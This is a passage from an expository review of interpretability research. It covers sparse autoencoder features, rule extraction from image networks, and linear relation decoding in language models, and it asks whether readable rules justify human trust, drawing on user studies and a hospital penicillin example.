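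According to Sawant and Krejčí's review, the features appear far more likely than raw units to have a single meaning. Researchers have extracted tens of millions of them from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified one associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, the model wrote as if it were the bridge. This result is stronger evidence for the feature's name than a list of examples that activate it, because it shows that the feature affects the output in the way the name suggests.

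The features still match human concepts imperfectly. Sawant and Krejčí report that an autoencoder may split one concept over several features or merge related concepts into one. In a comparison they cite, standard autoencoders found interpretable features, but these were much worse for controlling a model than features learned with supervision, because users had to change too many of them at once. The penalty favors short descriptions, whether or not they match the concepts people use.

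Someone also has to name each feature, usually from the inputs that activate it, and the feature may still respond to inputs that don't fit its name. A sparse autoencoder also doesn't create a representation of a pair. If the layer holds only separate descriptions of Victoria and Colin, the autoencoder's features will be properties of each person separately.

### Turning labelled units into rules

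Once units have names, they can serve as predicates in rules. Sawant and Krejčí describe how NeSyFOLD does this for image networks. It uses the last layer of kernels, small filters that scan the picture for a pattern. For each training image, it records a 1 for every kernel whose response passes a threshold and a 0 for the others. A rule learner then uses this table to find rules, with exceptions, that predict an image's class. For example, one rule for kitchens requires kernel 54 to be active and kernel 3 inactive.

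To name a kernel, NeSyFOLD takes the images that activate it most and compares the active region with hand-drawn outlines of objects. It chooses the object with the greatest overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two regions cover. The result can be a rule such as "a bedroom has a bed and a pillow and no sink". A training method that leaves only a few strong kernels for each class often makes the rule set more than 60% smaller without loss of accuracy.

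As with the matching of anonymous concepts, the best available name may be a poor one, and a poor name can turn a correct rule into a false explanation. Suppose unit 1 is labeled "crosswalk" and a rule classifies a picture as a street whenever unit 1 is active. The rule may describe exactly what the network does, but with the label inserted, the explanation would cite a crosswalk in many streets without one.

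A related system for vision transformers, NeSyViT, trains a new layer of nearly binary units before it extracts rules. One of its rules classifies a picture as a bathroom if it contains no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. Most scenes contain none of these objects, but the rule works because the system applies its rules in order and has only a few kinds of room to choose from. The rule therefore depends more on what the other rooms contain than on what a bathroom contains.

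NeuroLogic, from *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), checks more directly which part of a picture matters. It selects the units that contribute most to a class and gives each one the threshold that best separates the class from other images. A threshold's score is the share of the class above it plus the share of other images below it. If 90% of dog pictures are above the threshold and 80% of other pictures are below it, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. A unit's predicate is true when its activation is above its threshold.

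The program then records which combinations of predicates occur in the class and joins them with "or". In an example from Geng and colleagues, five images produce three combinations of four predicates: all four true, all but the fourth, and all but the third. Together these simplify to

P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ (P₃ ∨ P₄) → *class*

To find out what a predicate responds to, the researchers cover the region of the picture where the unit is most active. If the predicate becomes false, the region mattered. People then look at such regions from many pictures and name what they have in common. Geng and colleagues used this method to extract a rule by which ResNet, a widely used image network, recognises a dog from parts such as its nose, legs and ears. Covering a region tests its causal effect, but it removes everything there, including fur and colour, so labelling the concept "nose" still depends on human judgement.

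Both systems round activations to true or false, which discards information. In *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020), a logic program that approximated several layers of an image network lost more accuracy as the researchers chained more layers together.

Sawant and Krejčí raise the more basic objection that extracted rules often approximate which inputs a network assigns to which class without describing how it computes the class. Suppose the network in the NeuroLogic example adds up the four units, each worth 1 when active, and outputs "dog" when the total is at least 2.5, so any three active units are enough. If units 1 and 2 happen to be active in every dog picture in the data, and no other picture activates three units, the extracted rule agrees with the network on every picture in the data. But the rule wrongly requires unit 1 to be active. Switching off unit 1 while the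 other three are active would reveal this, since the network would still output "dog" and the rule would not.

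## Reading relations out of language models

Neural-symbolic systems have rules or predicates that a person can at least inspect, but language models don't. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. But if it continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", its weights must hold some information about who plays what. The usual way to look for such a relation goes back to a method that Hinton later developed with Alberto Paccanaro and tested on the family trees.

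### Relations as matrices

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) represents every concept as a vector (a list of numbers) and every relation as a matrix (a table of numbers). Multiplying the matrix for *father* by Colin's vector should give a vector close to his father's. Training has to find both the vectors and the matrices. Neural LP also multiplies matrices, but its matrices simply record the known facts.

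Their simplest example uses the digits 0 to 9 and operations such as "add 3", keeping only the last digit of the result. If the digits are placed around a circle, 36 degrees apart, the matrix for "add 3" rotates a vector by 108 degrees, which takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252. After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts, the system completed all 90 correctly. But it had learned a different order around the circle, in which 0 was followed by 3, 6 and 9, so "add 3" was a turn of about 36 degrees. Both orders give the right answers, much as RESCAL's coordinates can change without affecting its scores.

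Training cannot simply minimise the distance between the product and the right answer, because setting every vector to zero would achieve that perfectly. For each fact with first concept a, relation R and second concept b, Paccanaro and Hinton instead maximise the logarithm of

exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σ_v exp(−‖Ra − v‖²)

where v runs over all the concepts. This rewards a product for being closer to the right answer than to the others.

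Paccanaro and Hinton report in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding* that the method generalised better on the family trees than Hinton's original network or FOIL. On a larger, real family tree, nearly all its errors came from treating people as their own siblings. The matrices for *brother* and *sister* had come to mean "son of the parents of" and "daughter of the parents of", which the training facts did not rule out.

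A matrix also gives only one product per person, but Colin has two aunts. The product can equal both aunts' vectors only if those vectors are identical, so for such relations it can otherwise only be near both.

### A formula for one relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for similar matrices in models that nobody had trained to use them. In a transformer, each token has a vector that every layer updates. By the middle layers, the vector at the end of "Miles Davis" has accumulated facts about him. Call this vector s, and call o the final vector, from which the model predicts the next token. The layers in between compute o from s by a complicated function F, which also depends on the rest of the prompt. For one relation at a time, the researchers approximated F by

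o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W comes from the model's own derivatives, which measure how much each number in o changes when a number in s changes slightly. The offset b is o minus Ws. Suppose s and o are single numbers instead of vectors, s = 2 gives o = 5, and a tiny increase in s raises o by three times as much. Then W = 3 and b = 5 − 3 × 2 = −1, and if β is 1, the formula predicts o = 11 for a new subject with s = 4. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples of the relation, such as eight musicians and their instruments. They also scaled W up by a factor β, because the derivatives understate how much o differs between subjects. For GPT-J, the model they mainly studied, β was 2.25.

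The study covered 47 relations, from capital cities to past tenses, using only facts the model completed correctly. Decoding accuracy is the share of new subjects for which the formula gives the right object, judged by the object's first token. The literature calls this "faithfulness", but like fidelity, it only measures performance on a sample.

Decoding accuracy averaged 59% and was over 60% for almost half of the relations. The offset alone, with β set to zero, averaged 17%. The formula worked much worse on the subject's vector from before the first layer, which suggests that the early layers supply many of the facts.

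Hernandez and colleagues also ran the formula backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the final vector o′ that the model computes for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and solved for the change in s that should produce it:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, they inverted only the strongest directions of W, because inverting the weak ones amplifies noise. They added Δs to Miles Davis's vector, ran the remaining layers as usual, and counted the edit as successful if the model's top prediction became "guitar". On average, 81% of edits succeeded.

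| Relation | Different objects in the data | Decoding accuracy | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Instrument a person plays | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| A person's mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| A person's father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 6% | 31% |

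### Relations that resist

Most of the lowest-scoring relations have names of people or companies as their objects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in one layer.

Another explanation is that some facts are barely present in the subject's vector unless the prompt is about them. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) put entities into the prompt "{} is known for" and used the model's derivatives to rank the words that each entity's vector makes likely. They then found where the model's answer for a particular relation ranked. The ranking uses no information about the relation, but the answer's position in it predicted decoding accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. In six other models, the largest with 27 billion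 parameters, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

This fits what the model writes when prompted for general facts. It mentioned a city's country 96% of the time but a person's father only 11% of the time. The explanation works less well at the extremes. The gender of a first name is easy to decode, probably because there are only two possible answers, even though no name is known for its gender. Fathers are even harder to decode than the ranking predicts. The evidence is also correlational, as Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge.

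Some of the scores are less meaningful than they look. In the data on where people studied, 29 of the 69 universities have names beginning with "University", and OLMo answers with that word for 54 of 91 people. A formula that always produced "University" would therefore match the model's answer 59% of the time without containing any information about where anyone studied. In other cases the vector seems to describe the wrong person. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top-ranked words included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel better.

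The method can also cause a low score. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear readout to predict, from a sentence alone, how a model would answer a question about it, such as whether the sentence is in the past, present or future tense. For tense in the model Gemma-2, their readout had an F1 score of 95 out of 100 against the model's own answers, compared with 48 for the derivative method. The two methods needed different prompts, which may account for some of the gap. None of the questions had more than 20 possible answers, so the result doesn't show whether training would also help with relations that have many more, such as a person's father or a company's CEO.

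### One matrix for several relations

A formula that gives the right country for nearly every capital city may not be specific to the relation between capitals and countries. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested for specificity by applying each relation's formula to the subjects of every other relation. For the original 47 relations, this cross-evaluation gives a 47 × 47 table of scores. The diagonal holds the usual decoding accuracies, and the other scores would be close to zero if every formula were specific to its own relation.

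Many were not, and several scores exceeded 0.7. For example, the formula for the first letter of a word worked on superlatives, probably because "biggest" and "big" start with the same letters. Christ and colleagues then put together 79 relations with deliberate overlaps, and the high scores formed blocks. One block contained relations whose answer is a country, and another contained opposites of adjectives and of nouns. A third included computer chips with their makers and theorems with the mathematicians they are named after. The meanings of these relations have little in common, and their formulas seem to do little more than pass the subject on. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed similar blocks.

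The researchers conclude that the formulas extract coarse properties, such as "country of", instead of distinct relations. In the gender block, the formulas for the stereotypical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a character trait each scored about 65% on the others' subjects, but with two possible answers, always giving the more common one scores at least 50%. High scores in the country block are more convincing because a lucky guess is less likely there.

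The mistake in the original name is easy to make because eight capitals and their countries fit "country associated with" as well as they fit "country of a capital". Testing the formula on a hundred more capitals wouldn't show which relation it computes, but testing it on foods would, because only the broader relation maps sushi to Japan. The car's *red_light* was ambiguous in the same way. Any component that researchers find with a particular dataset, whether a matrix or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, may do more than the dataset's title suggests.

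Christ and colleagues also found that the matrices are highly redundant. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so each matrix has almost 17 million and all 47 have about 788 million. They replaced these with one shared structure, which takes a vector for the relation and generates its matrix. The structure consists of a small three-dimensional block of numbers and three tables that connect it to the much longer vectors for the subject, relation and object. If the block measures 50 by 8 by 50, for instance, the total is

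4,096 × (50 + 8 + 50) + 50 × 8 × 50 = 462,368 numbers.

Shared structures with under a million numbers decoded the 47 relations more accurately than the separate matrices, which averaged 41%. Part of the advantage comes from training, since the shared structures were trained directly on the correct objects, while each separate matrix came from eight examples. But the shared structures also beat simplified matrices trained one by one on the same objective. The gains were smaller on subjects left out of training. Across the 79 relations, the shared structure was right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing a relation's most common object.

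Compression alone does not show that relations share properties like "country of", because the original 47 relations compress well even though they overlap little, with most of the high scores on the diagonal. A better test is whether the structure can generate a matrix for a relation it was not trained on. Outside arithmetic, it could do so only when the new relation was so close to one from training that their matrices were interchangeable. After training on some arithmetic operations of the form "plus X" or "times X", the structure averaged 96% on others, perhaps because such operations form a regular family, like the rotations of Paccanaro and Hinton's circle.

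### What the matrix and the offset each contribute

Cross-evaluation applies a whole formula to new subjects. Rohweder and colleagues instead combined the offset from one relation's formula with the matrix from another's. They tested these combinations on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and on 24 athletes. The table shows how many objects each combination predicted correctly.

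| Relation | Own offset and matrix | Own offset, matrix from the paired relation | Offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 12 of 22 | 12 of 22 | 0 |
| Largest city of a country | 12 of 22 | 8 of 22 | 0 |
| Position an athlete plays | 19 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 7 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 6 |

The matrix for largest cities found capitals as well as the capital matrix did when paired with the capital offset. This suggests that the matrix mostly carries information about the subject, and the offset determines which relation the formula computes. The result supports Christ and colleagues' doubts about naming a matrix after one relation. But it also limits their conclusion, because a complete formula, with both matrix and offset, can distinguish a country's capital from its largest city, so "city of" would be too coarse a name for it.

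The offset matters much less for word forms. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested 14 such relations, such as that between a noun and its plural. In GPT-J, the matrix alone reached a decoding accuracy of 90%, against 95% with the offset. For their other relations, which concern facts and meanings, the figures were 40% and 61%. The gap was wider when they tested Llama-7b on the colours of things in several languages. The matrix alone was right 19% of the time and the full formula 70%, while adding the offset directly to the subject's vector, without the matrix, gave 45%. Which half of the formula holds the relation therefore varies from case to case.

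### Decodable is not the same as used

A relation is decodable if some readout can recover its objects from the subject's vector. The model uses that information only if it affects the answer. Hernandez and colleagues produced a case where the information was often decodable but the model did not use it. They gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and let it complete the sentence once more. Over 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. Their formula, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first 54% of the time.

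How researchers obtain a readout affects how much it reveals about what the model uses. A trained readout can pick up any pattern in the vectors, including ones that the later layers ignore. A readout computed from derivatives at least starts from the effect of s on the output. Xia and Kalita used derivatives but ran no edits, relying on Hernandez and colleagues' finding that relations with high decoding accuracy also tend to be easy to edit.

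Valer and colleagues trained their readout to match the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Llama-3.1 scored 63 against the correct labels when asked whether sentences were subjective, slightly worse than always choosing the more common label. The readout still predicted the model's answers with a score of 88, so a successful readout is no evidence that the decoded answer is true. Valer and colleagues leave to future work whether the readout could be used to steer the model.

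*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* offers an account of how a model might use such information. In it, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects. Each subject's vector turned out to be roughly a sum of vectors, one for each of its attributes, and a small network picked out the attribute that the question asked for. They tested this in two ways:

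- They changed one attribute in a subject's vector. The model gave the new answer for that relation and mostly kept its old answers for the others.
- They froze the network and built new subject vectors for an entirely new set of facts. The model answered many questions about these facts without further training.

When models were too small to store all their facts, about four in five of their errors were correct attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, like giving a person's occupation when asked for their birthplace. This pattern fits the same account.

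Ravfogel and colleagues also tested trained linear readouts on real language models, using facts from Wikipedia. The readouts found the right object 53% to 55% of the time, about three to four times as often as always guessing the most common one. One would expect this if real models also store sums of attributes, but the researchers did not edit these models, and they state that this evidence is correlational.

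Hernandez and colleagues' edits are more direct evidence of use, since they changed a real model's answers, but they show less about the formula. Edits usually succeeded more often than the formula matched the model. For the relation between a task and the tool that does it, 76% of edits worked, although decoding accuracy was only 29%. A direction in the vector can therefore influence the answer even when the formula describes the computation poorly.

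Their measure of success also covers only the relation being edited. Replacing Miles Davis's whole vector with Cat Stevens's would pass the test for instruments, but would presumably also change the model's answer about his birthplace. An edit would show that the model uses a separate representation of *plays the instrument* only if the model's other answers stayed the same, which Ravfogel and colleagues checked in their small transformer. This check matters more if Christ and colleagues are right that a matrix can extract countries in general, because an edit through such a matrix could change several facts at once.

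## How far readable rules justify trust

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) follows a common distinction in human-factors research between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a choice to act on a system's advice. A person can trust a system and rely on it even when its advice is bad. Readable rules justify trust only if they provide evidence that people should rely on the system, not just a feeling of confidence.

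Explanations can increase confidence without improving decisions. The same paper cites controlled experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice without making better decisions, and others in which citations increased trust even when the cited sources gave weak support. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the explanations more tended to report relying more on the AI, while those who checked the evidence tended to report relying less. The correlation for checking was weak (−0.29), and distrust may have caused the checking, as with the participant who said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

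Some evaluations measure only whether people think they understand an explanation. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) asked 12 people about two explanations, and for each one, nine said it made sense on first reading. Their answers don't show whether they could have predicted what the program would do next.

### Four premises

The argument from readable rules to trust needs four premises:

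1. The rules on display are the rules that the system follows.
2. The predicates mean what their names suggest.
3. The reader understands the rules well enough to spot errors.
4. The rules hold where people will use the system.

Suppose a hospital has a program that decides from scanned records who may receive penicillin. It displays one rule, in which y is an allergy test that patient x has taken:

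*tested*(x, y) ∧ *negative*(y) → *may_receive*(x)

A doctor who reads this rule and finds no fault in it has good reason to rely on the program if all four premises are true. In each row of the table, only one premise is false.

| False premise | What is wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The program follows the rule on display | A network makes the decisions, and it also approves anyone with a long record of prescriptions | Some patients receive penicillin without a negative test |
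| *Negative* means a negative result | The network looks for a signature, which only the negative forms had in training | Patients with signed positive results receive penicillin |
| The doctor can spot errors in the rule | The doctor would have accepted a rule that checked a relative's test just as readily | No patient comes to harm, but the doctor's approval is no evidence that the program is safe |
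| The rule holds in this hospital | The program comes from a hospital that repeats the test every year, while this one keeps results for decades | Patients who have become allergic since their test receive penicillin |

The first premise is false for most rules that researchers extract from networks, although designs such as max-Neural-LP make it true. In Bizzaro and Daniele's tic-tac-toe experiment, the formula from a rival network, DLN, failed once they rounded its soft weights to definite choices.

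The second premise can be false even when nobody has overlooked a shortcut, because imperfect rules sometimes produce the right answer only from false facts. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, trained a system to read short texts about relatives and derive how two people are related. For one text, the rules could not derive the answer from the true facts, and the system reached it by outputting the false fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son.

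### Rules as the model itself

If a model consists of rules, nobody has to extract them. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in a 2019 paper that urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Rudin argued that an extracted explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, while one that matched it in 90% of cases would be wrong in the other 10%, and the user could not tell which cases those were.

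Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) note in their review *Symbols and Neurons* that some researchers consider this belief a myth. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences. It predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts.

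This argument is strong when the rule's conditions are entries in a table, such as age and earlier offences. A neural predicate reintroduces a black box, because the rule then depends on a network to classify the image. The digit program's addition rule needs no extraction either, but it does not determine which images the network will classify as a 3.

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates several meanings of "interpretable", including that a person could work through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time and that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning on its own. A person could not work through a list of thousands of rules in reasonable time, but might manage a small neural network. Lipton therefore denied that rule lists and decision trees are interpretable merely because of their form.

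Even a short list of rules can obscure the reason for a decision. Suppose a lender has one rule that approves applicants with a steady income and a guarantor, and another that approves applicants with a steady income and no guarantor. The first rule makes the guarantor look like a reason for approval, although a steady income is enough under the two rules together. When many rules overlap, finding the conditions that matter can be NP-hard, and no fast general method is known for such problems. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) therefore starts from the view that explaining rule-based models still requires a computer, and examines when a person could do it by hand.

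Marra and colleagues call neural-symbolic systems interpretable by design, provided that the reasoning is bounded and the meanings are aligned. They add that a trace through the symbols is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network produced the symbols. With these conditions, their claim is defensible, but "by design" is generous because someone still has to check after training that the meanings are aligned. Meeting both conditions also does not show whether the rules will hold in a new setting, which Marra and colleagues treat as a question for research.

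### Whether people can follow the rules

Researchers have much less evidence about how people respond to readable rules than about the rules themselves. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep networks, and found that few tested the methods with people.

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) object that writers who stress comprehensibility, including Lipton, offer no definitive test of it. They propose one modelled on reading tests for schoolchildren. People study a program briefly and then apply it to new cases, and their average accuracy measures how comprehensible the program is to people like them. The AI researcher Donald Michie's term "ultra-strong" describes a learning system if people who see what it has learned do better than people who see only the examples.

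The first experiment involved 78 cognitive science students who had all taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. They answered seven questions about each of four family relations, without being told the name of the relation. Only 32 recognised the program for *ancestor*, a recursive program that defines an ancestor as a parent or a parent of an ancestor. Those 32 averaged 5.75 correct answers out of seven, while the 39 who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. Students also did better when the programs' conditions used *mother* and *father* instead of *q1* and *q2*. The predicate names in this experiment were all correct, but a wrong name would presumably influence readers just as much, which would make a badly grounded predicate more dangerous than an anonymous one.

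The second experiment disguised the grandparent relation as a chemical reaction. Of 22 students who tried to work out the rule from examples, one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of seven on the questions, then 5.24 after seeing the rules that a program called Metagol had learned. Practice may have helped, but a separate group of 21 who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. The learned rules clearly helped, but even with them, students trained in logic got between a quarter and two fifths of the questions wrong on average, though each rule was only two steps long.

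Rules can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a learned strategy for noughts and crosses. Three trials with the ordinary game showed no consistent effect, partly because adults already played it well. So the researchers disguised it as the Island Game, where players win by taking all three territories of an island or three territories with the same resource.

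The researchers recruited participants online, selected 58 with middling scores on a first test, and split them into two groups of 29. Both groups practised on nine positions and saw the right answers. One group also received explanations in words and pictures, based on the learned rules. The last test had five questions on positions that a player could win in one move, five on wins in two moves and five on wins in three.

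| Position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | None detected |
| Win in two moves | Better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Worse after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

The rule for two moves is to choose a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third place is free. The strategy for three moves takes seven rules when written out in full. Ai and colleagues explain the results by a "cognitive window", meaning that an explanation helps only if the learner can take in all of it and using it takes less effort than solving the problem directly.

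The first limit is measured by the number of programs a learner would have to choose between. With four templates, two predicates and two conditions per rule, there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules. That makes about a thousand programs of two rules, a million of four, and 34 billion of seven. The participants' own descriptions of the three-move strategy suggested that the online group could handle two rules and a group of students four. But these estimates came from the same experiment that was then used to confirm them, so the window needs an independent test. The student group was also tiny, with two people learning alone and seven learning with explanations in the main comparison.

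*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested two ways of shortening explanations. Participants saw two examples of a plant with some property, each with an explanation, and then classified six new plants without help. Merging details, such as replacing "water" and "mud" with "water or mud", made people more accurate. Removing irrelevant details made them faster.

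Removing details from a rule makes it easier to understand, but the shortened rule matches the original only within a chosen set of cases. In one illustration, a flower has a scent if its leaves are spiky, its habitat is wet and its head is larger than its leaves. Every flower in the set has spiky leaves, so the shortened rule omits that condition. Outside the set, it would wrongly predict a scent for a smooth-leaved flower that meets the other two conditions.

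Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025), in *Rule2Text*, used language models to translate rules from knowledge graphs into ordinary prose, because the graphs' odd labels make the rules hard to read. But fluent prose may not teach people anything. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had a program learn how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test divides the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven yields 0.54 bits. Language models then explained the learned rules, and three models, two of which had also written explanations, graded the results.

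The graders preferred the generated explanations to fixed templates from earlier studies, although those templates had helped people learn. Some highly graded explanations ignored the structure of the circuit, and the researchers had to exclude them. In the trial with people, participants learned no better with the generated explanations than on their own. Short explanations by an expert helped only the learners who had started out better than others. Ai and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

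In all of these teaching experiments, the machine had learned a correct strategy, so participants only had to apply it. Spotting an error requires knowledge that the rules do not contain. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, 2022) argues that without intuitions about the task, people can learn from an explanation how a model decides but not where it is wrong. Someone who knew nothing about families could perfectly apply the false rule that a person's brother is also that person's son without noticing the error.

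Accurate explanations don't guarantee even the easier kind of understanding, the ability to predict a system's decisions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions from explanations that marked the important parts of a signal. When the explanations were fully correct, only some participants scored well above chance. Rules might work better than marked signals, but the study did not test them.

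### Scoring explanations without readers

Trials with people are slow, so researchers often score explanations automatically. In *Interpretable Link Prediction via Neural-Symbolic Reasoning*, Castellano Ontiveros, Bonabi Mobaraki and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the quality of explanations for missing facts in knowledge graphs. Their system, I-SBR, repeatedly applies rules to scores from ComplEx, a model that represents entities and relations as lists of numbers. Each derived fact takes its score from its strongest proof, so a user can trace it back through a tree of earlier facts.

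The paper reports the mean reciprocal rank, which measures how highly the system ranks the right answer. If the right answers to three questions rank first, second and fourth, they score 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for an average of 0.58. The paper also reports "coherence", the share of questions on which I-SBR and ComplEx give the same top answer.

| Dataset | ComplEx, mean reciprocal rank | I-SBR, mean reciprocal rank | Coherence |
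|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, medium | 0.976 | 0.969 | 0.942 |
| Countries, hard | 0.866 | 0.983 | 0.800 |
| Family | 0.787 | 0.764 | 0.654 |
| WordNet | 0.384 | 0.382 | 0.365 |

Coherence is a poor measure of how good an explanation is. On the hard version of the countries data, ComplEx put the right answer first 81% of the time, so a system that was always right would have a coherence of only 0.81. I-SBR's 0.80 partly reflects the ComplEx mistakes it corrected. Agreement between top answers also doesn't show that a proof describes how ComplEx reached its answer.

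On the family data, I-SBR ranked the right person first for 76% of the questions, and allowing it ten guesses added almost nothing. It was right on every question that the rules could prove, so about a quarter of the questions had no proof. ComplEx, by contrast, placed the right person in its top ten for 95% of all the questions.

None of these automatic scores depends on whether the rules in a proof are true, or on whether readers notice false ones. One published proof concludes that person 1256 is the son of person 286, because 1256 is a nephew of 286's sister. That step is invalid if 286 has another sibling, who could be the parent instead. A reader who understands family relationships can find this mistake in a few seconds.

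### Rules in a new setting

A rule can work throughout the training data and fail elsewhere. One rule in the countries data places a country on the same continent as its neighbour. This correctly places the United States in the Americas because it borders Canada, but would wrongly place Papua New Guinea in Asia because it borders Indonesia.

*Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic Programming for Sentence Classification* (Sen, Danilevsky and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the best evidence that readers can correct for this. Its network, RuleNN, learns rules that classify sentences in legal contracts. IBM was the first party in all the training contracts, while the test contracts came from a wider range of companies. RuleNN learned 188 rules for sentences about communication between the parties. One required a sentence to mention a notice or communication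 and to be in the future tense.

Four data scientists each spent half an hour choosing and editing rules, and kept about six to eight. They dropped a condition about tense from one rule, since a sentence in the present tense can also require a notice. The edited rule found 5% more of the relevant sentences with about the same precision. The researchers then combined the choices of every group of three participants, and three of the four combinations beat a black-box network by about 25% on F1 score for contracts from new companies.

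So readers can find a condition that suits the training data but not the wider task. These participants worked in favourable circumstances, though. The predicates came from grammatical analysis and hand-made word lists, so their meanings were mostly reliable. The participants could also test each edit on the training data, and no comparison group saw only the test results, so it is unclear how much reading the rules helped them.

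A system with a correct rule can still give wrong answers if its predicates fail in a new setting. Stein and colleagues added noise to images, but not enough to make them hard for people to read. The accuracy of the trained neural-symbolic systems fell by 21 percentage points on handwritten arithmetic and 11 on leaves. The rules of arithmetic still applied to the noisy images, but the networks recognised the symbols less reliably. When a general-purpose model supplied the symbols instead, accuracy fell by six points on both tasks.

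### What a proof about predicates guarantees

With explicit rules, a computer can prove that a system will never break a given requirement, or check each output as it appears. Marra and colleagues distinguish such checks from penalties in training, which discourage violations but can be outweighed by other training goals. A "shield" is a check that blocks or corrects a forbidden action before the system takes it.

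In the hospital, a shield could block every approval unless *negative* is true. It would then be certain that

P(approval | positive test) ≤ P(*negative* is true | positive test)

The left side is the chance that a patient with a positive result receives approval, and the right side is the chance that the network misreads the result. If it misreads 2% of positive forms, at most 2% of these patients can be approved. If *negative* responds to signatures and every form has one, the limit is 100%, and the shield protects none of these patients even though it still works exactly as specified.

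The proof is still useful because it reduces a question about the whole program to a question about one predicate. The hospital can answer that question with labelled forms, but they need to be its own, since the error rate may differ elsewhere.

Marra and colleagues give an extreme example of a requirement that a system can meet without doing its job. A network is given images of three handwritten digits and is trained only to make the first two add up to the third. It can meet this requirement by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. A verifier would confirm that the requirement holds for every possible set of images.

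Guarantees are strongest for symbols that need little interpretation. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes that AI agents expose readable checkpoints, such as the amount of a refund, that people can inspect and change before the agent acts. A program can compare that amount with the price the customer paid without learning what either number means. A checkpoint such as "the customer has a valid complaint" would be much harder to guarantee.

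### Correcting concepts by hand

Readable predicates also let a user correct a system. In the earlier example with two digit images, the probability that the digits add up to 8 was 0.74. If a user confirms that the second image is a 5, that probability rises to 0.9, which is the probability that the first image is a 3. Marra and colleagues also suggest training the system further on such corrections so that it does not repeat the mistake on similar images.

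Correcting a network's predictions by hand works only if the predicates have roughly their intended meanings. Suppose a network reads a 3 and a 5 as a 5 and a 3, which leaves the sum unchanged. If a user correctly changes the first digit to 3, the program adds 3 and 3 and outputs 6 instead of 8. Yang requires checkpoints to be meaningful to people and to affect the output when someone changes them. The swapped digits meet only the second requirement.

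Correcting a system's concepts is therefore a good way to test it, especially when its answers are already right. If users keep having to fix the concepts behind right answers, the system is probably relying on a shortcut. If correcting all the concepts makes the answers worse, the rules are wrong or were adapted to incorrect concepts.

Stein and colleagues found a case like this in a program that identifies plants from the edge, shape and texture of a leaf. Among leaves that the trained system identified correctly and the general-purpose model did not, people disagreed with the trained system about the edge in 59% of cases and about the shape in 60%. For one leaf, the general-purpose model reported a smooth edge, and the program then named the wrong species. The trained system reported fine teeth and got the species right. A user who changed "fine teeth" to match what the photograph seemed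 to show would have made the answer wrong.

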